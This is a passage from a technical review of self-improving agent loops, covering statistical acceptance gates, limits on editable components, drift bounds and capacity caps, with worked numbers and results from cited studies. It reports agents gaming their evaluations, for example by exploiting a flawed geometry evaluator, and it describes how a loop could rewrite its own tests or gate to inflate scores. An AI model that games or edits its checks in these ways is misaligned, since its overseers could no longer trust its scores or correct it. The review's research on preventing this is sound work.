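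The two tests differed in simulations where the researchers set the effect of each change. With the error budget, 0.15 to 0.20 percent of runs had a false acceptance, compared with 3.35 to 3.95 percent with the ordinary test. Nearly all of the false acceptances that the budget prevented involved useless changes, not harmful ones. When no available improvement was larger than 0.10, the loop accepted an average of 0.3 real improvements per run with the budget, compared with 1.3 with the ordinary test. The budget therefore makes most sense when even one false acceptance would cause serious problems.

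The team also used the gate while training an image classifier. The first candidate, trained at a lower learning rate, beat the incumbent by 11.9 points on 25,000 randomly drawn test images, and the gate accepted it. The second had beaten its parent by 0.4 points on the images used to choose it but did no better than its parent in the confirmation test, so the gate rejected it. On 12,804 other images, the accepted change raised accuracy from 65.4 to 77.4 percent, and the rejected one would have added 0.04 points. Two decisions are too few to estimate how often the gate makes mistakes. The revised paper no longer counts several improvements from earlier experiments as certified, because their published bounds didn't support certification.

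### How many tasks a small gain requires

A strict gate needs a lot of evidence to recognise a small improvement. Power is the probability that a test accepts a candidate that really is better. For scores between 0 and 1 and a true gain of μ, Wu and colleagues show that a simple fixed-size test has a power of at least 1 − β if the number of paired tasks is greater than

$$n = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\alpha_k}} + \sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\beta}}\right)^2$$

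Suppose that a rewrite raises the share of tickets the support agent solves by 2 percentage points, and the company wants 80 percent power. Then μ is 0.02 and β is 0.2, so $2/\mu^2$ is 5,000. At the first attempt, $\alpha_1$ is 0.025 and

$$n = 5{,}000 \times (1.921 + 1.269)^2 \approx 51{,}000$$

At the tenth attempt, $\alpha_{10}$ is 0.00045. The first square root rises to 2.774, and *n* to about 82,000.

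Agent benchmarks are far smaller than this. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested its agents on at most 200 SWE-bench tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks. With 200 tasks, the formula guarantees 80 percent power at the first attempt only if the gain is at least about 32 points. The support company would need all the tickets it receives in 170 days, with a good answer for each, to confirm one gain of 2 points.

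The formula is pessimistic because it covers any scores between 0 and 1, including very noisy ones. For tasks that an agent either solves or fails, an exact test on the tasks where the two versions differ can need far fewer tasks. If the rewrite fixes 5 percent of tickets and spoils 3 percent, the gain is again 2 points, but the exact test needs only about 1,700 tickets at the first attempt and 3,500 at the tenth, which is still many times the company's 200.

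With 200 tickets, the company can confirm only larger gains. If the two versions differ on 20 tickets, the candidate must win at least 15 of them to pass the exact test at the first attempt, which is a net gain of 5 points. At the tenth attempt, it must win at least 18, a net gain of 8 points.

The number of tasks required depends more on the size of the gain than on the number of attempts. Halving the gain quadruples the required number of tasks, while going from the first attempt to the ninetieth only slightly more than doubles it, to about 112,000 in the formula. A company that plans exactly 90 attempts could instead divide the budget equally among them, and each would need about 80,000 tasks.

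### When fixing failures spoils successes

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, consider a common kind of edit, which fixes some failures but may spoil tasks that the agent already solves. Their preprint from September 2026 asks how large the first effect must be to justify the second. Let *Z* be the share of tasks that the incumbent fails. *L* is the candidate's gain on these tasks, counted as a share of all tasks. *D* is the average size of the change, in either direction, on the tasks that the incumbent solves. Then

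$$U(c) - U(s) \ge L - (1-Z)\,D$$

Suppose the support agent fails 30 percent of its tickets and a candidate solves a third of these, so *L* is 0.10. If the candidate's success rate on each of the other tickets changes by 0.10 on average, it loses at most 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07 on them. The candidate is therefore at least 3 percentage points better overall.

Cai and colleagues propose a gate that sets a minimum for *L* and a maximum, *d*, for *D*. It accepts a candidate only if an overall gain remains after subtracting the largest permitted loss and the estimation errors. (They call this Two-Gate validation, but it is unrelated to the Two-Gate rule that limits an agent's capacity.) If the errors of all accepted changes stay within a total budget, the guaranteed gains from those changes add up over the run.

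Subtracting the largest permitted loss creates a ceiling. The gate can't confirm any further improvement unless

$$U(s) < 1 - (1-Z)\,d - \varepsilon$$

where ε is the total estimation error. If each ticket is simply solved or not, *Z* equals 1 − *U*(*s*). With *d* at 0.10 and ε at 0.05, the agent must then solve less than 0.95/1.10, or about 86 percent, of its tickets. Above that level it could still improve, but this gate would reject every improvement. The ceiling comes from the gate's method of checking, whereas the ceiling discussed earlier came from the agent's reachable set.

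A different gate can raise this ceiling by subtracting the losses it measures instead of the largest permitted loss. A candidate that spoils nothing can then pass even when the incumbent is already very good. But as the incumbent improves, the remaining gains become smaller and harder to detect. For tasks with partial credit, Cai and colleagues prove that the number of test runs needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to 1/*u*, where *u* is the incumbent's distance from a perfect average score. They also show that a testing plan is sufficient in which the number of tasks and the runs per task each grow roughly with 1/*u*², so the total number of runs grows roughly with 1/*u*⁴. Halving *u* therefore doubles the worst-case lower bound and multiplies the total runs in their plan by about 16.

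Their experiment shows how a loop can stall even when it has good candidates. A language model proposed 288 scaffold edits for DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems, and the gate accepted two after testing them on 48 tasks per group. The researchers then gave every working candidate three new runs on each of 56 other tasks. Now 26 to 39 percent met the target, depending on how the model had produced the edits. The target was a gain of at least 0.05 from failed tasks and an average change of at most 0.50 on solved ones.

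These percentages overstate the number of missed improvements because, with such a generous limit on solved tasks, the inequality guarantees an overall gain only if the incumbent fails more than 90 percent of tasks. One rejected candidate provides stronger evidence of a missed improvement. In the original test, its estimated gain from failed tasks was 0.146, but the lower confidence bound was 0.038, below the required 0.05. Additional runs supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the 56 tasks, which suggests that the edit was useful but the original test had provided too little evidence to accept it.

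### SEA

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds statistical gates into a larger system called SEA, released in July 2026. The base model stays frozen, but the loop can change the scaffold and how likely the agent is to use each of its short strategy instructions. The loop records each decision and the error budget used.

The design for scaffold edits runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks and calculates an anytime-valid lower bound on the gain. It then uses the sensitivity from performative prediction to estimate how far the edit itself shifts the results, and subtracts that estimate from the bound. If the bound is too low, the incumbent stays. The gate allows a small negative tolerance, so a series of accepted edits could still cause bio-creep unless the tolerance is zero.

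Sengupta also shows that a natural spending rule for an endless loop exceeds the budget δ. The rule gives attempt *k* a share of $\delta/[2k\log^2(k+1)]$, and these shares add up to about 1.69δ. SEA replaces the 2 with about 3.39 so that the total is exactly δ.

Sengupta ran SEA on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. The control was the same system with its self-improvement methods switched off. With GLM 5.2 as the base model, SEA solved 28 tasks and the control solved 24. With a GPT model, SEA solved 34 and the control solved 29. Each figure comes from a single run. Even if SEA solved every task that the control solved, an exact test would give a probability of 1/16 for a lead of four by luck, and 1/32 for a lead of five. Wu and colleagues' gate requires a probability of at most 1/40 at the first attempt, so neither result would pass.

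These runs also left out the gate for scaffold edits because it took too long, so they provide no evidence that the gate works. They mostly measured search methods. In one, the model reads a bug report, writes tests that fail on the faulty code, and then uses those tests to check its repairs. Sengupta states that nobody has proved the gate safe when the agent proposes its own edits and each edit changes the data.

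One smaller mechanism in SEA showed the value of testing a plausible fix. Many of the agent's edits failed to apply, apparently because the model had copied formatting marks from the bug report. Removing the marks helped in none of 34 recorded failures, so the system didn't adopt this seemingly obvious fix.

### Where the guarantee ends

The error budget covers one score on one source of tasks. If customers' problems change, a version that was better in March may be worse in June. Feng and colleagues simulated versions whose accuracy rose and fell at different times. Their strictest policy approved updates that were only temporarily better, and its sensitivity averaged 68.7 percent over the run, compared with 71.2 percent for a program that never changed. The policy still worked when all versions got better and worse together, because their ranking stayed the same.

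Reusing a test set causes a different problem. The support agent's nightly rewrite never sees the 200 test tickets, but each acceptance favours wording that happens to suit them. ZayxShawn reused test questions this way and treats the effect on the whole loop as something to measure, since the theorem doesn't cover it. Wu and colleagues show that new random draws from a fixed pool keep the test valid even if items repeat, but the certificate then applies only to that pool. The company could draw 51,000 times from its 200 tickets and prove that the agent had improved on them, without learning whether it had improved for new customers.

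An average score is also a poor measure of how often rare, serious mistakes happen. If the agent makes no serious mistakes on 200 tickets, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At 300 tickets a day, that would be four or five serious mistakes a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tickets with no serious mistakes. A candidate can receive a valid certificate for a higher average and still introduce a mistake that the company would never accept. A separate limit, such as the payment system's cap on refunds, can protect against some of these mistakes without any testing.

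Finally, the error budget may leave too little power to detect later improvements. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, with at most 512 observations, the test had a 28.7 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.10 at the ordinary 5 percent level, but only a 4.6 percent chance at the tenth attempt under the error budget. No test with the same limits could exceed 14.6 percent at that attempt. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the evidence each attempt can gather is limited, such a loop will accept only finitely many changes, even if it runs forever and real improvements remain. The loop therefore settles eventually, but the proof gives no useful estimate of when.

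The support company could slow this decline by testing less often. With 20 differing tickets, a candidate on the ninetieth night would have to win all 20. If the company tested one bundle of edits a week, the bundle tested around that date would have to win 18. However, a harmful edit could pass unnoticed in a bundle of useful ones. The company could also let the budget renew itself, as Feng and colleagues do with their window of 15 time points, but it would then lose the guarantee for the life of the loop. Feng and colleagues conclude that no fully automatic policy they studied provides both permanent error control and quick approval of good updates. They suggest letting the automatic gate handle updates for a couple of years at a time and having human experts review the whole system in between.

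## Limits on which parts may change and how far

A gate judges each change after the loop has proposed it. Designers can also rule out some changes in advance, however good the evidence for them looks. They can restrict which parts of the agent the loop may edit, and they can restrict how far the agent's behaviour may move. If *M* is the set of versions that differ from the founder only in the editable parts, bounded self-modification requires that

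$$S_k \in M \quad \text{and} \quad D(S_k, S_0) \le B$$

for every round *k*, where *D* is drift and *B* is the most drift the designers will accept.

A loop can meet one of these conditions and break the other. Suppose the nightly rewrite is allowed to edit only the support agent's refund file. Adding an instruction to refuse all refunds would stay within that limit but could change the decision on every refund ticket. A complete rewrite of the agent's control code would go outside the file but might not change any decisions.

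### What three recent loops may edit

*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lets its loop edit only an agent's safety prompt and its bank of safety skills, while the tools and the connections to the environment stay fixed. Each proposal changes one component. The loop runs the old and new scaffolds on the same tasks and keeps the edit only if the average reward rises by a set margin and nothing gets worse in safety, ordinary tasks or the execution of tool calls. Changing one component at a time makes it easier to see what caused a difference, although edits that pass separately can still be unsafe together.

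The model then trains on runs that use the edited prompt and skills. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded fell from 2.37 to 0.79 percent, and the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 59.79 to 61.86 percent. These figures measure the combined effect of the scaffold edits and the training.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, choose the editable parts for each task. In their system, HASE, one model with 8 billion weights solves tasks, edits its scaffold and trains on the results. For text classification, the model may change its memory and how it selects context. For two geometry problems, it may also change the local evaluator, the program that scores its solutions during training. The researchers keep the evaluator fixed where it is already simple and reliable, or where automatic repair would be too risky, as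 in simulated financial trading.

Xu let the agent edit nearly the whole scaffold. Any file may change, including the system prompt, the tools and the code that decides when a task is finished. The agent also runs on this scaffold while editing it, so each edit changes how it makes the next one.

| System | The loop may edit | Stays fixed | An edit stays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEvolve | Safety prompt and skills; training changes the weights | Tools and environment interfaces | It scores higher on the same tasks and passes the checks for regressions |
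| HASE | Prompt, memory or context, depending on the task; sometimes the local evaluator; training changes the weights | The real-world evaluator | It does best in a review, or repairs known errors in the local evaluator |
| Xu's loop | Every file of the scaffold | Model weights, the interface that runs the agent, the outer checks | It runs and stays within a limit on added lines |

### Why the evaluator and the gate belong in the protected layer

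Suppose the support agent solves 140 of its 200 test tickets. If the nightly rewrite could edit the test set, deleting the other 60 tickets would raise the score from 70 to 100 percent without improving any replies. If it could edit the gate, one accepted edit could lower the standard for all later ones. An error budget, or any other claim about the whole life of the loop, depends on the gate's rules staying the same, so it no longer holds once the loop can change them.

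Telling the agent not to touch the gate is weak protection, because the loop may rewrite the agent's instructions. The company needs to run the gate and the tests under an account whose files the nightly program can't change. Xu placed all the safeguards outside the scaffold, including isolated sandboxes, limited network access and a scan of the agents' runs for cheating. Xu recommends the same arrangement for deployment, along with a review of the evolved code.

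Write-protecting an evaluator doesn't stop an agent from exploiting its existing flaws. Zhang and colleagues report that in some runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents raised their scores by gaming the evaluation.

In one geometry problem in HASE, the model had to place circles in a square without overlaps. At first, the local evaluator checked neither the edges of the square nor overlaps between circles. The model found an arrangement that scored 35.46 on this evaluator and zero on the real-world evaluator, while the best valid arrangement in the experiment scored 2.636. If the researchers had only locked the local evaluator, it would have kept rewarding invalid arrangements.

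### Hyperagents: editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents edit their own code, but a fixed procedure designed for coding tasks determines what they try to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) makes this procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including its own code. The meta agent's initial instruction is only to modify any part of the codebase. It can also read earlier versions' results and see how many rounds remain.

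The researchers tested the system on two tasks besides coding. In paper review, an agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper, and its score is the share of correct predictions. In robotics, the agent writes the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores over five runs on test tasks that the loop never used.

| System | Paper review | Robotics |
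|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents, with the initial meta agent making all edits | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to the tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, complete | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The rise from zero in paper review exaggerates the improvement. The initial agent scored zero because its answers had the wrong format, and a coin toss would be right half the time. A human-designed reviewing agent scored 0.630. On both tasks, the complete system's lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine could be due to chance, so the results mainly show that an editable procedure can replace the manual adaptation. On the full Polyglot coding benchmark, the hyperagents' score rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

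A transfer experiment gives better evidence that the procedure itself improved. The researchers took meta agents from the paper review and robotics runs, froze them, and had them improve a different agent that grades solutions to olympiad math problems. After 50 rounds, the median gain was 0.620, compared with zero for the initial meta agent. Transferring only the task agent produced a gain of 0.100. The transferred meta agents came from versions that had added records of past scores and a memory of what earlier edits had done. Part of the gain again came from getting the output format right.

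When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, hyperagents with a transferred start reached 0.640 and those with the original start reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. The transferred procedure improved agents faster, but the experiment doesn't show that it leads to a higher final score or that gains accelerate.

Zhang and colleagues kept the language model, the tasks and the evaluation fixed, and in the main experiments they also kept the rule for choosing parents fixed. They hid the test tasks from the agents, but they acknowledge that an agent could still game the scores used during the search. A fixed evaluation also doesn't restrict behaviour it doesn't measure, such as the skipped certificate checks in Roesner and Kohno's experiment.

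### Who checks a change to the checker

If a loop may edit its gate, something has to check the new gate. If the loop may also edit that check, the check needs its own check, and so on without end. *Hyperagents* describes a similar regress for improvement, where adding a system to improve the meta agent only moves the limitation up a level. A program that can rewrite itself avoids that regress. The same approach doesn't work for checking, because a faulty gate may approve a replacement with the same fault.

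One way to end the regress is to make the gate immutable. In their paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. Claims about the gate then apply to every round, but the loop can never correct a mistake in the gate.

At the end of each training phase, HASE instead sends selected solutions to the external, real-world evaluator and records every case where the local evaluator disagrees. It accepts a change to the local evaluator only if the change resolves more of these cases without breaking any that the local evaluator already handles correctly. In the circle problem, the first repair added the missing checks for edges and overlaps. A later arrangement exploited the local evaluator's overlap tolerance, which was $10^{-8}$ instead of the specified $10^{-12}$, and a second repair corrected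 the tolerance. The two evaluators then agreed for the rest of the run.

Luo and colleagues point out that agreement on known cases doesn't guarantee agreement on future ones. The method also depends on an outside judgement that is always right. Geometry can supply one, but the support company would need people to grade a sample of replies, and an error in its local evaluator could last until the next review.

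A loop can also require each new gate to pass the old one. Let $A_k$ be the set of versions that the gate in round *k* would accept. If every replacement satisfies

$$A_{k+1} \subseteq A_k$$

then no later gate can accept a version that the original gate would reject. The simplest way to guarantee this is to keep the old gate and add a test to it. But the gates can then only become stricter, so a mistaken rejection is permanent, and the loop may eventually accept nothing.

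A looser version of this rule can fail gradually. Suppose the company keeps 50 candidates that it knows are bad, and the rule lets each new gate accept one that the previous gate rejected. After 20 replacements, the gate could accept 20 of the 50. Requiring every new gate to reject all 50 prevents this for those candidates.

### Trust regions

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has a well-developed method for limiting how much behaviour changes in a single step. The program chooses actions by a rule called a policy. It can use data from its current policy to estimate whether another action would have been better in the situations that policy encounters. A new policy will encounter different situations, so the estimate becomes less reliable the more the new policy differs from the current one.

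Sham Kakade and John Langford addressed this in 2002 with conservative policy iteration, which mixes a small share of a new policy into the current one instead of replacing it. In 2015, John Schulman and colleagues extended the idea to other kinds of policy change in Trust Region Policy Optimization. Their bound is

$$J(\pi') \ge J(\pi) + G - \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

Here *J* is the expected total reward, π is the current policy and π′ is the new one. *G* is the gain estimated from the situations the current policy encounters, and α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any situation. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count less, and ε is the most that a single action could gain or lose compared with following the current policy.

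With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the last term, which is the correction, equals 360α². If the estimated gain is 5α, then at α = 0.01 the gain is 0.05 and the correction is 0.036, so the new policy is at least 0.014 better. At α = 0.02, the estimated gain doubles to 0.10 but the correction quadruples to 0.144, so the bound no longer guarantees an improvement. The trust region is the range of changes small enough for the estimate to be reliable, which in this example means α below about 0.014.

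This bound is hard to apply to skill files because α depends on the most affected situation, however rare. If an edit reverses the decision on only 2 percent of tickets, α is 1 and the bound is useless. The company could return to the original idea of mixing and send a random 2 percent of tickets to the candidate, so that no ticket would have more than a 2 percent chance of a different decision. The bound would still cover only expected reward, and it would need estimates of ε and *G* that nobody has for a free-text edit.

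### Twenty small edits

Limits on single steps add up, as in the *MMLA* bound on drift. If each edit changes at most 2 percent of decisions relative to the incumbent, then after 20 edits

$$D(S_{20}, S_0) \le \sum_{k=1}^{20} D(S_k, S_{k-1}) \le 20 \times 0.02 = 0.40$$

Each edit to the support agent may change its decision on at most 4 of the 200 test tickets. If 20 edits each change the decision on a different four tickets, the agent will treat 80 tickets differently from the original, even though each edit stayed within the limit. The edits could overlap or cancel out, but the limit doesn't require them to.

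A limit anchored to the founder compares every candidate with the founder directly. With a limit of 10 percent, a candidate in any round may differ from the founder on at most 20 test tickets. The first five edits could use up this allowance. A later edit could then pass only if it left the decisions on the other tickets unchanged or restored some of the founder's decisions. If the decision determines whether a ticket gets solved, the candidate's test score must also stay within 10 points of the founder's.

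SafeEvolve's training gives the model no further credit for changing an action's probability beyond a set ratio to its value under the previous policy, and it penalises distance from a fixed reference model. Because both work through the training objective, they discourage large changes but don't strictly limit how far the model can move.

The company would first have to run the founder twice on the same tickets, because a language model can make different decisions even without an edit. It would also need stricter limits for some decisions, because otherwise all 20 tickets in an overall allowance could be refunds issued without an identity check.

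### Regularised scaffold updates

In machine learning, regularisation means restricting a model so that it doesn't fit the peculiarities of its training data too closely. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, apply this to scaffold edits. Their loop may change any part of the scaffold, but it limits how many separate edits one candidate can combine:

$$b_t = b_{\min} + \frac{b_{\max} - b_{\min}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

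The edit budget *b*, rounded to a whole number, falls from its maximum to its minimum over *T* rounds. The loop can therefore try bold combinations of edits early, while later changes are easier to trace to a cause. Xu used the same curve for the number of added lines, which fell from 500 to 441, 300, 159 and 100.

Xia and colleagues also set a floor under the score. A candidate must satisfy

$$\hat S(H') \ge S^* - \delta$$

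where $\hat S(H')$ is its measured score, $S^*$ is the best score so far, and δ is the variation they saw when they tested the founder repeatedly. If the best score is 90 and δ is 1, no later version can enter with less than 89. This prevents the bio-creep that a tolerance measured from each incumbent would allow. The highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, however, so this floor may reject versions that are as good as the best one.

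Other rules require a larger gain from candidates that use more tokens, and mark parts of the scaffold for deletion when they no longer bring gains. A model also screens edits before testing and rejects any that contain answers or details specific to the training tasks.

The researchers ran the loop on 120 legal tasks with Claude Opus 4.8. They then tested the scaffolds on 40 other legal tasks and on three benchmarks of professional work that the loop had never used.

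| Version | Training tasks | New legal tasks | Other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| No regularisation | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Limits on acceptance only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 million |
| Limits on proposals only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 million |
| All limits | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The limits reduced the gain on the training tasks from 3.4 points to 1.1, but raised the gain on the other benchmarks from 0.6 to 3.9. On new legal tasks, the evolved versions scored within half a point of each other, so the limits helped only when the kind of task changed.

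A language model grades most of these tasks, so a scaffold could have gained points by writing in a style the judge prefers. This can't explain the results in engineering design, where simulations and other fixed tests grade the work. Scores there rose by 4.9 points in training and 4.3 on a separate benchmark. The researchers removed the rules in groups, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the edit budget. The rules also don't limit drift, so a scaffold could satisfy all of them and still make very different decisions from the founder.

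### What the limits cost

Restricting which parts a loop may edit can exclude very useful changes. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of searches in a large document collection, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34 percent with Xu's original scaffold and 90 percent with the evolved one. With the original, the agent had failed on 65 tasks because a search returned more text than the model could read. The evolved scaffold shortened such outputs, and the agent solved 57 of those tasks. A loop that may edit only prompts and skills could have told the agent to search more narrowly, but it couldn't have fixed the scaffold's code.

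Scores on the other four benchmarks that the loop hadn't used rose by only 1.6 points on average, which could be chance. A wide choice of editable parts therefore mattered most where the founder had an obvious fault. The models also left much of their freedom unused. None of the evolved scaffolds contained skills, a memory or subagents, although Xu's instructions gave them as examples.

Anchoring also limits improvement. If the founder solves 70 percent of the test tickets, a drift limit of 10 percent keeps every later version at or below 80 percent, even if all its changes are corrections. A new refund policy could make the founder wrong on more tickets than the limit allows a later version to change, and people would then have to choose a new anchor. After four such resets in a year, the agent could differ from the original founder on half of the tickets, so each new anchor needs as careful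 a check as the founder did.

Limits on the length of edits are easy to enforce, but length is a poor measure of behavioural change. In Xu's last round, which allowed 100 new lines, GPT-5.6 Sol added a rule that made one category of tasks impossible to complete in GAIA2, a benchmark for assistants. The GAIA2 score fell from 47 to 38. Over three rounds, GPT-5.6 Luna cut its scaffold's retained conversation history from 480,000 to 48,000 characters, a change that may need only a new number in the code. The agent lost users' requests and repeatedly inspected its surroundings until time ran out. Xu's budget also doesn't count deletions, so removing a line that requires an identity check would use none of it.

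A short edit is still easier for people to review. Xu introduced the budget because earlier loops had accumulated rules that suited only individual tasks. But to limit changes in behaviour, the company has to run the founder and the candidate on the same tickets and compare their decisions. The choice of tickets matters a lot. Before the harmful GAIA2 edit, the loop had rerun a sample of tasks it could already solve, but the sample happened to contain none from the affected category.

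## Caps on capacity and on measured capability

Even if every edit is small and stays inside the permitted files, a loop can, after enough rounds, produce an agent with abilities its designers never wanted. A cap sets a level that no version may exceed, whatever path the loop takes. Designers can cap four things, but they can infer little from a cap on one about the other three.

| What the cap limits | Example for the support agent | How the company checks it |
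|---|---|---|
| Statistical capacity, the range of decision patterns the loop can choose from | The nightly rewrite may only choose between two approved versions of each skill file | Counts the possible versions before the loop runs |
| Measured ability | The agent may solve at most 10 percent of a set of break-in exercises | Tests each version |
| Resources | The loop may use at most 500 test runs a night | Meters the runs |
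| Permissions | The agent may not pay a refund above the limit | Enforces the limit in the payment system |

Capacity and ability are easy to confuse. An agent that can store a separate answer for each of a million old tickets has a large capacity, but it may handle new tickets badly. Giving it a script that reads the network's status page may improve its ability a lot while adding almost no capacity.

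### Measuring capacity

The usual measure of capacity is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. Suppose the support agent sends a refund request to a human if the amount is above a threshold that the loop can choose. For a single request, some thresholds send it to a human and others don't. For two requests of different amounts, such as \$20 and \$50, a threshold can send both, neither or only the larger one, but never only the smaller one. The VC dimension of this family is therefore 1.

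A family that can fit any answers will also fit accidental ones, so larger families need more data. If *K* is the VC dimension, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error on *n* examples differs from the true error, for every predictor in the family at once, by at most

$$\varepsilon = c\sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on the data. With *c* = 1 and δ = 0.05, keeping ε at 0.05 takes about 1,600 examples for a VC dimension of 1, about 21,000 for a dimension of 50 and about 401,000 for a dimension of 1,000. No number of examples is enough if the dimension is infinite.

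The same formula applies whatever process generates the examples, provided they are independent draws from one fixed source. Learning theorists call a family distribution-free PAC learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough for every such source. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

### When the loop chooses the family

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, study learners that can replace their own family of predictors. The revised version of their paper, titled *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, corrects several of the original theorems. Its central object is the policy-reachable envelope, which contains every predictor in every family that the loop could reach under its own rules:

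$$\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}} = \bigcup_{H \text{ reachable}} H$$

According to the theorem, the envelope is distribution-free PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is finite, the formula above covers every predictor the loop might ever select, so enough data will reveal a bad one. If it is infinite, the envelope can fit any labels on arbitrarily large sets of examples, so for any sample size, learning fails on some source of data.

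A loop can cross this boundary through edits that are each harmless. Suppose a classifier outputs yes wherever a polynomial is positive. A polynomial of degree *d* changes sign at most *d* times, so the family of such classifiers has a VC dimension of *d* + 1. If each edit may raise the degree by one, the loop's family has a finite VC dimension after every edit, but its envelope contains polynomials of every degree and so has an infinite VC dimension.

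Capping the degree at 49 would limit the envelope's dimension to 50. But capping each family separately is not generally enough. Suppose each version of the support agent contains one fixed list of ticket numbers to pass to a human. A family with a single predictor has a VC dimension of zero, so each version looks safe on its own. But if the loop can write any list, the lists together can label any set of tickets in any way. The paper's first version mistakenly capped only the largest reachable family, and the revision caps the union of all reachable families instead.

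Wang and colleagues also describe a loop that is certain to cross the boundary. Its utility function rewards a good fit to the available data and adds a small bonus for capacity, and some edit can always increase capacity without worsening the fit. Every such edit raises the utility, so the loop accepts them forever. Few real loops reward capacity directly, but a gate that checks only the score on known tickets won't stop capacity from growing if the extra capacity helps the agent match them.

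Crossing the boundary removes a worst-case guarantee, but the agent may still do well on real data. Large neural networks often perform well on new examples even though their capacity is far too high for the formula to guarantee it, as the revised paper acknowledges. A numerical experiment in the first version gives a modest example of the danger. A learner that kept enlarging its family ended with a test loss of 0.409, while a learner with a cap stopped after a few edits and ended at 0.350.

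### The Two-Gate rule

The cap in that experiment came from a rule with two conditions. Designers first fix a large reference family, $\mathcal{G}_K$, with a VC dimension of at most *K*. The loop accepts a candidate only if

$$\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}}) \le \hat R_V(h_{\text{old}}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau) \quad \text{and} \quad H_{\text{new}} \subseteq \mathcal{G}_K$$

Here $\hat R_V$ is the error measured on validation examples, which the learner doesn't train on, and $\varepsilon_V$ is the largest measurement error from the formula above. The margin τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting. The rule subtracts $\varepsilon_V$ twice because the measurements may overstate the incumbent's error and understate the candidate's. With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ.

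Suppose *K* is 50, the company has 10,000 validation examples, the failure probability is 0.05, the margin is 0.02 and the unknown constant is 1. Then

$$\varepsilon_V = \sqrt{\frac{50 + \ln 20}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.073, \qquad 2\varepsilon_V + \tau \approx 0.166$$

A candidate must therefore beat the incumbent by about 17 percentage points on the validation examples for the gate to certify an improvement of 2 points. If the true constant is larger than 1, the required margin is larger too.

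The Two-Gate rule needs more data than the error budget for a single attempt, but it can reuse that data. Under the error budget, detecting a gain of this size with 80 percent power takes about 740 tasks at the first attempt and 1,200 at the tenth, according to its fixed-size formula. Each attempt needs new tasks, so 10,000 tasks would cover about nine attempts. The Two-Gate rule can use the same 10,000 examples for any number of attempts, because the bound already covers every predictor in the reference family. This holds only if the designers fix the family, the cap and the margin before they look at the validation data. The paper's appendix is stricter and calls for fresh data if validation results also guide the proposals.

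The rule also limits how often the agent can change. If the true error starts at 0.30 and no predictor in the reference family can get below 0.10, then

$$\text{accepted edits} \le \frac{0.30 - 0.10}{0.02} = 10$$

The limit of ten is correct but very loose in this example. Three accepted edits would require the measured error to fall by at least 0.50. The true error can fall by only 0.20, and measurement error can add at most 0.073 at each end, so the measured error can fall by at most about 0.35. So at most two edits can pass. If the founder's measured error is exactly 0.30, only one can pass, because a second would take the measured error below zero. Even five accepted edits would require about 340,000 validation examples.

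Before the run, a designer can be 95 percent confident that this loop will accept no more than two changes. But much of this stability comes from a lack of evidence, since the gate will also reject a real improvement of 10 points unless random error raises the measured gain by another 7.

A company can raise the cap as it collects more data. If the validation set grows from 10,000 to 40,000 examples and the cap doubles from 50 to 100, the required gain still falls from 17 to about 12 points. Each new cap has its own guarantee for that amount of data, but no single guarantee covers a cap that grows forever.

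The revised paper also gives a weaker guarantee about the final result than the original did. If the learner always picks the predictor that best fits its training data, the last predictor will be nearly as good as the best one in the last family the loop accepted. A much better family may exist within the cap without the loop ever proposing it.

### A cap on total step size

When a loop trains a model's weights, the family can stay the same while the training procedure changes. Training moves the weights in many small steps, and Wang and colleagues limit the sum of the step sizes, which they call the step-mass, *M*. On average, the true error exceeds the training error by at most

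$$\frac{2LG}{m}\, M e^{\beta M}$$

*m* is the number of training examples. *L* limits how fast the loss changes as the weights move, *G* limits the slope used in each step, and β limits how fast that slope changes.

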